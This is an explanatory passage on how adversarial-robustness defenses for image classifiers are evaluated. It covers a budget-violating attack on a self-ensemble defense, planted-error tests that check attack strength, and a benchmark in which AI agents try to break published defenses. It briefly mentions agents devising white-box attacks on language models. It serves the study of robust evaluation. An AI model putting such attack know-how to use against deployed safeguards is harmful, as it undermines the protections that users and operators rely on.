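If an attacker has already altered the image, the counterattack is supposed to push it away from the wrong class. The paper reports that a budget of 4/255 makes CLIP significantly more robust.

An attacker who knows about the counterattack can choose an image that is still misclassified after it. The evaluator should include the PGD loop in the attack, try both the loop's real gradient and a simple substitute, and average over any random starting points. Attacking CLIP alone would only be a gray-box test. The paper describes hedge defense as the most similar defense for other kinds of models. In Croce and colleagues' table, hedge defense's robust accuracy fell from a reported 65.70% to 61.0%, two points below that of its base model.

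### An attack that broke its own limit

Evaluators can make mistakes in the other direction too and report that a defense is weaker than it is. This happened with the multi-resolution self-ensemble, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, feeds them to a network together, and takes class scores from several layers instead of only the last. A rule called CrossMax combines the scores:

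1. For each layer, subtract its highest score from all its scores.
2. For each class, subtract its highest remaining score across the layers.
3. Output the third-highest remaining score for each class.

The evidence for the defense included a gradient test as well as AutoAttack. Starting from a plain gray image and following the gradient toward a class produced recognizable pictures of that class. Earlier researchers had seen similar behavior in robust models, and it suggested that attacks could make progress against the defense.

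In November 2024, four researchers reported that an adaptive attack reduced the defense's accuracy to nearly zero. While trying to reproduce this result, Fort found that the attack had exceeded its budget. As Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, explains, the attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its own changes within 8/255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of the original image. In symbols, the code enforced

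‖xᵣ − xᵣ₋₁‖ ≤ 8/255, when it should have enforced ‖xᵣ − x₀‖ ≤ 8/255.

Fort measured total changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds, the total change could reach 160/255, which is 20 times the limit of 8/255. Two of the four researchers acknowledged the mistake in December, one by email and one in public.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) is the corrected report, and it adds the work of a second group that had attacked the defense independently. It reports what each stage of an adaptive attack contributed. All figures are averages of ten runs on 100 images, at the correct budget of 8/255.

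| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, tested on the real defense | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with averaged gradients (EOT) | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further steps and draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this attack and the second group's | 10.9% | 13.6% |

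Zhang and colleagues made their largest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 by replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores and making adversarial images for that version. When they tested these images on the real defense, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The images should have failed if CrossMax had been the source of real robustness, so the drop showed that CrossMax had mainly been making errors harder for the attack to find.

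The correction changed the measured accuracy, but the defense is still far less robust than AutoAttack suggested, though it keeps some robustness. Fort separately measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 with a properly limited attack. This is compatible with the 13.8% figure because Fort used a stronger version of the defense that takes scores from all 54 layers of the network, while Zhang and colleagues trained their models with the publicly released code.

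Fort also objects to counting every changed prediction as an error. At a lecture, Fort showed an audience two successfully attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Like the model, most people saw a road in the altered image of a house and a mountain in the altered image of the sea. If an attacker can change what a picture shows within 8/255, the usual assumption that changes this small preserve the correct label fails for that picture. However, two images and a limited choice of answers are weak evidence of how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues found that some but not all of their changes were recognizable in this way. They also point out that recognizable gradients don't imply robustness, since an earlier defense, ME-Net, had them too and was only slightly robust.

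The mistake was easy to detect once someone looked at the images themselves. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that one program save the attacked images to disk and a second, separate program test them:

```
for each original image x, attacked image x_adv and true class y:
    check that the largest value of |x_adv − x| is at most 8/255
    check that every color value is within the valid range
    run the complete, unmodified defense on x_adv
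    record an error if the prediction is not y
```

Publishing the saved images would let anyone repeat the test without running the attack. If an attack fails, no similar automated test can confirm that it was good enough.

### Planting errors for the attack to find

A different kind of test can show that an attack was too weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the defended network so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then check whether the attack finds them. For each test image, the procedure is:

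1. Remove the network's last layer and keep everything before it.
2. Create random altered copies of the image, some well inside the budget and others exactly at its edge.
3. Run all the copies through the remaining network and train a new last layer to separate the two groups. The original image belongs with the inner group.
4. If the new layer separates the groups perfectly, run the original attack on this two-class system. If it doesn't, skip the image.

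Every copy at the edge is now an adversarial example, because it is within the budget and belongs to a different class from the original. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds an error, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 95%.

They also run a random search that tries about as many images as the attack. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, the planted errors are too easy to find and a high score means little. Adding more inner copies or moving the boundary between the classes closer to the edge copies makes the test harder. Even a good attack can fail an overly hard test, so they recommend starting with a hard version, easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random search still does much worse.

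Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses whose evaluations had turned out to be too weak. It flagged eleven, two of which had not been broken before. For one of those two, the attack found only 4% of the planted errors because a mistake in the evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the mistake and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted error, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

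The other defense was a detector, which the original attack had ignored. Attacking both the classifier and the detector reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%. For detectors, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The first version uses planted errors that the detector accepts. The second reverses the attacker's goal, so the attack has to find images that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

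The test missed two weak evaluations. In one, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked, but the evaluation code made it avoid the model's predicted class instead of the true class. As a result, when the model had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The planted test can't detect this error because its two-class system always classifies the original image correctly.

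A low score proves that the attack is inadequate, but the defense may still be strong. Even with a high score, the test shows only that the attack can find errors like the planted ones. Several attacks that broke defenses in the study still scored below 95%, so stronger attacks may exist.

The test also needs care when a defense changes the last layer, because the test replaces that layer. For DUCAT, a plain two-class layer would have no dummy classes, and an ordinary attack might easily pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues advise rebuilding the same mechanism in the two-class version, which here would mean giving each class its own dummy. The original evaluation of the self-ensemble found only 60% of the planted errors, so this test would have given reason to doubt the reported accuracies before anyone designed a better attack.

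### Standardized or adaptive tests

The main advantage of a standardized test is that everyone runs the same attack, which Croce and colleagues argue lets researchers track progress systematically. Running the test also takes little skill. Adaptive attacks take expert time for every defense, and their results depend on who designs them. A defense that three groups have attacked for months may have a lower published accuracy than one that nobody has examined, even if the first defense is more robust.

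Robust accuracies are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the self-ensemble scored 61.8%, DUCAT 58.61%, and the standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 46.74%. Under adaptive attacks, the self-ensemble fell to about 11% and DUCAT to about 30%, so the adversarially trained network ranked first instead of last. The self-ensemble result comes from 100 images and a larger network, but those differences are far too small to explain the reversal.

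Adaptive attacks don't always need much compute. DAWA found more errors on DUCAT in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900. The effort went into understanding the defense and writing the loss, and future evaluators of dummy-class defenses can reuse that work. Zhang and colleagues think breaking a defense now seldom requires new research ideas and mostly requires applying known techniques thoroughly.

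The word "adaptive" in a results table doesn't show that the attack was strong enough. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, and nearly all the designers had already run adaptive attacks of their own. Designers have little reason to keep looking for a stronger attack once their defense appears to work. A description of what the defense relies on and how the attack targets it is more convincing, and so is a high score for the attack on a planted test of suitable difficulty. The planted test also restores some standardization, because it checks attacks with the same procedure even when every defense needs a different one.

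An adaptive attack adds little for plain adversarially trained networks, because AutoAttack already measures their robustness well. For a plug-in component, AutoAttack is only a useful first test. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense paper to a mathematical proof. Readers should assume that the claim is false until the evaluation gives good reason to believe it. A flaw in the evaluation is enough to reject the argument, even without a successful attack.

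### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Researchers have since begun to test that view with AI agents, which can read papers and write and run code. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how many published defenses an agent can break by itself. The agent gets the defense's paper and code and must alter 1,000 images within a fixed budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy.

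Published defenses can be hard to check even when their code is public. While building the benchmark, the researchers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the defenses from only 46 of them to run. The others usually failed because of outdated software or missing instructions. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 defenses from an online course. The course defenses use similar ideas but have clean code written for students.

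The best agent in the first version of the study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. It had to work in four stages, so the researchers could see where it got stuck:

| Stage | Defenses completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and get class scores | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with a single gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps (PGD) | 11 |

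Most failures came from old or complicated code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library that has since changed a great deal. Other failures resembled those of human evaluators. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful gradient. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never identified a correct remedy.

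Success on the course exercises was a poor guide to success on real defenses. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 real defenses, while the agent with the newer model broke 13 exercises and 11 real defenses. The cost per defense ranged from $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 with OpenAI's o1.

A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both versions, so these figures probably understate what agents can do in late 2026. In a related field, *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that devised white-box attacks on language models and outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

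A score of 100% may not be possible on the benchmark, because some defenses may really be robust. For example, an adversarially trained network with 85% clean accuracy and 50% true robust accuracy would never count as broken. The threshold also makes the score a rough measure for plug-in defenses, where the question is often whether the component adds three points or none. An agent could erase such a gain without coming close to halving the clean accuracy.

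Agents could still make adaptive testing much less work, since a separate program can check every image they produce. Their failures are harder to interpret. If an agent that breaks about a third of published defenses fails to break a given one, that defense may be robust, or the agent may not have managed to run the defense's code.
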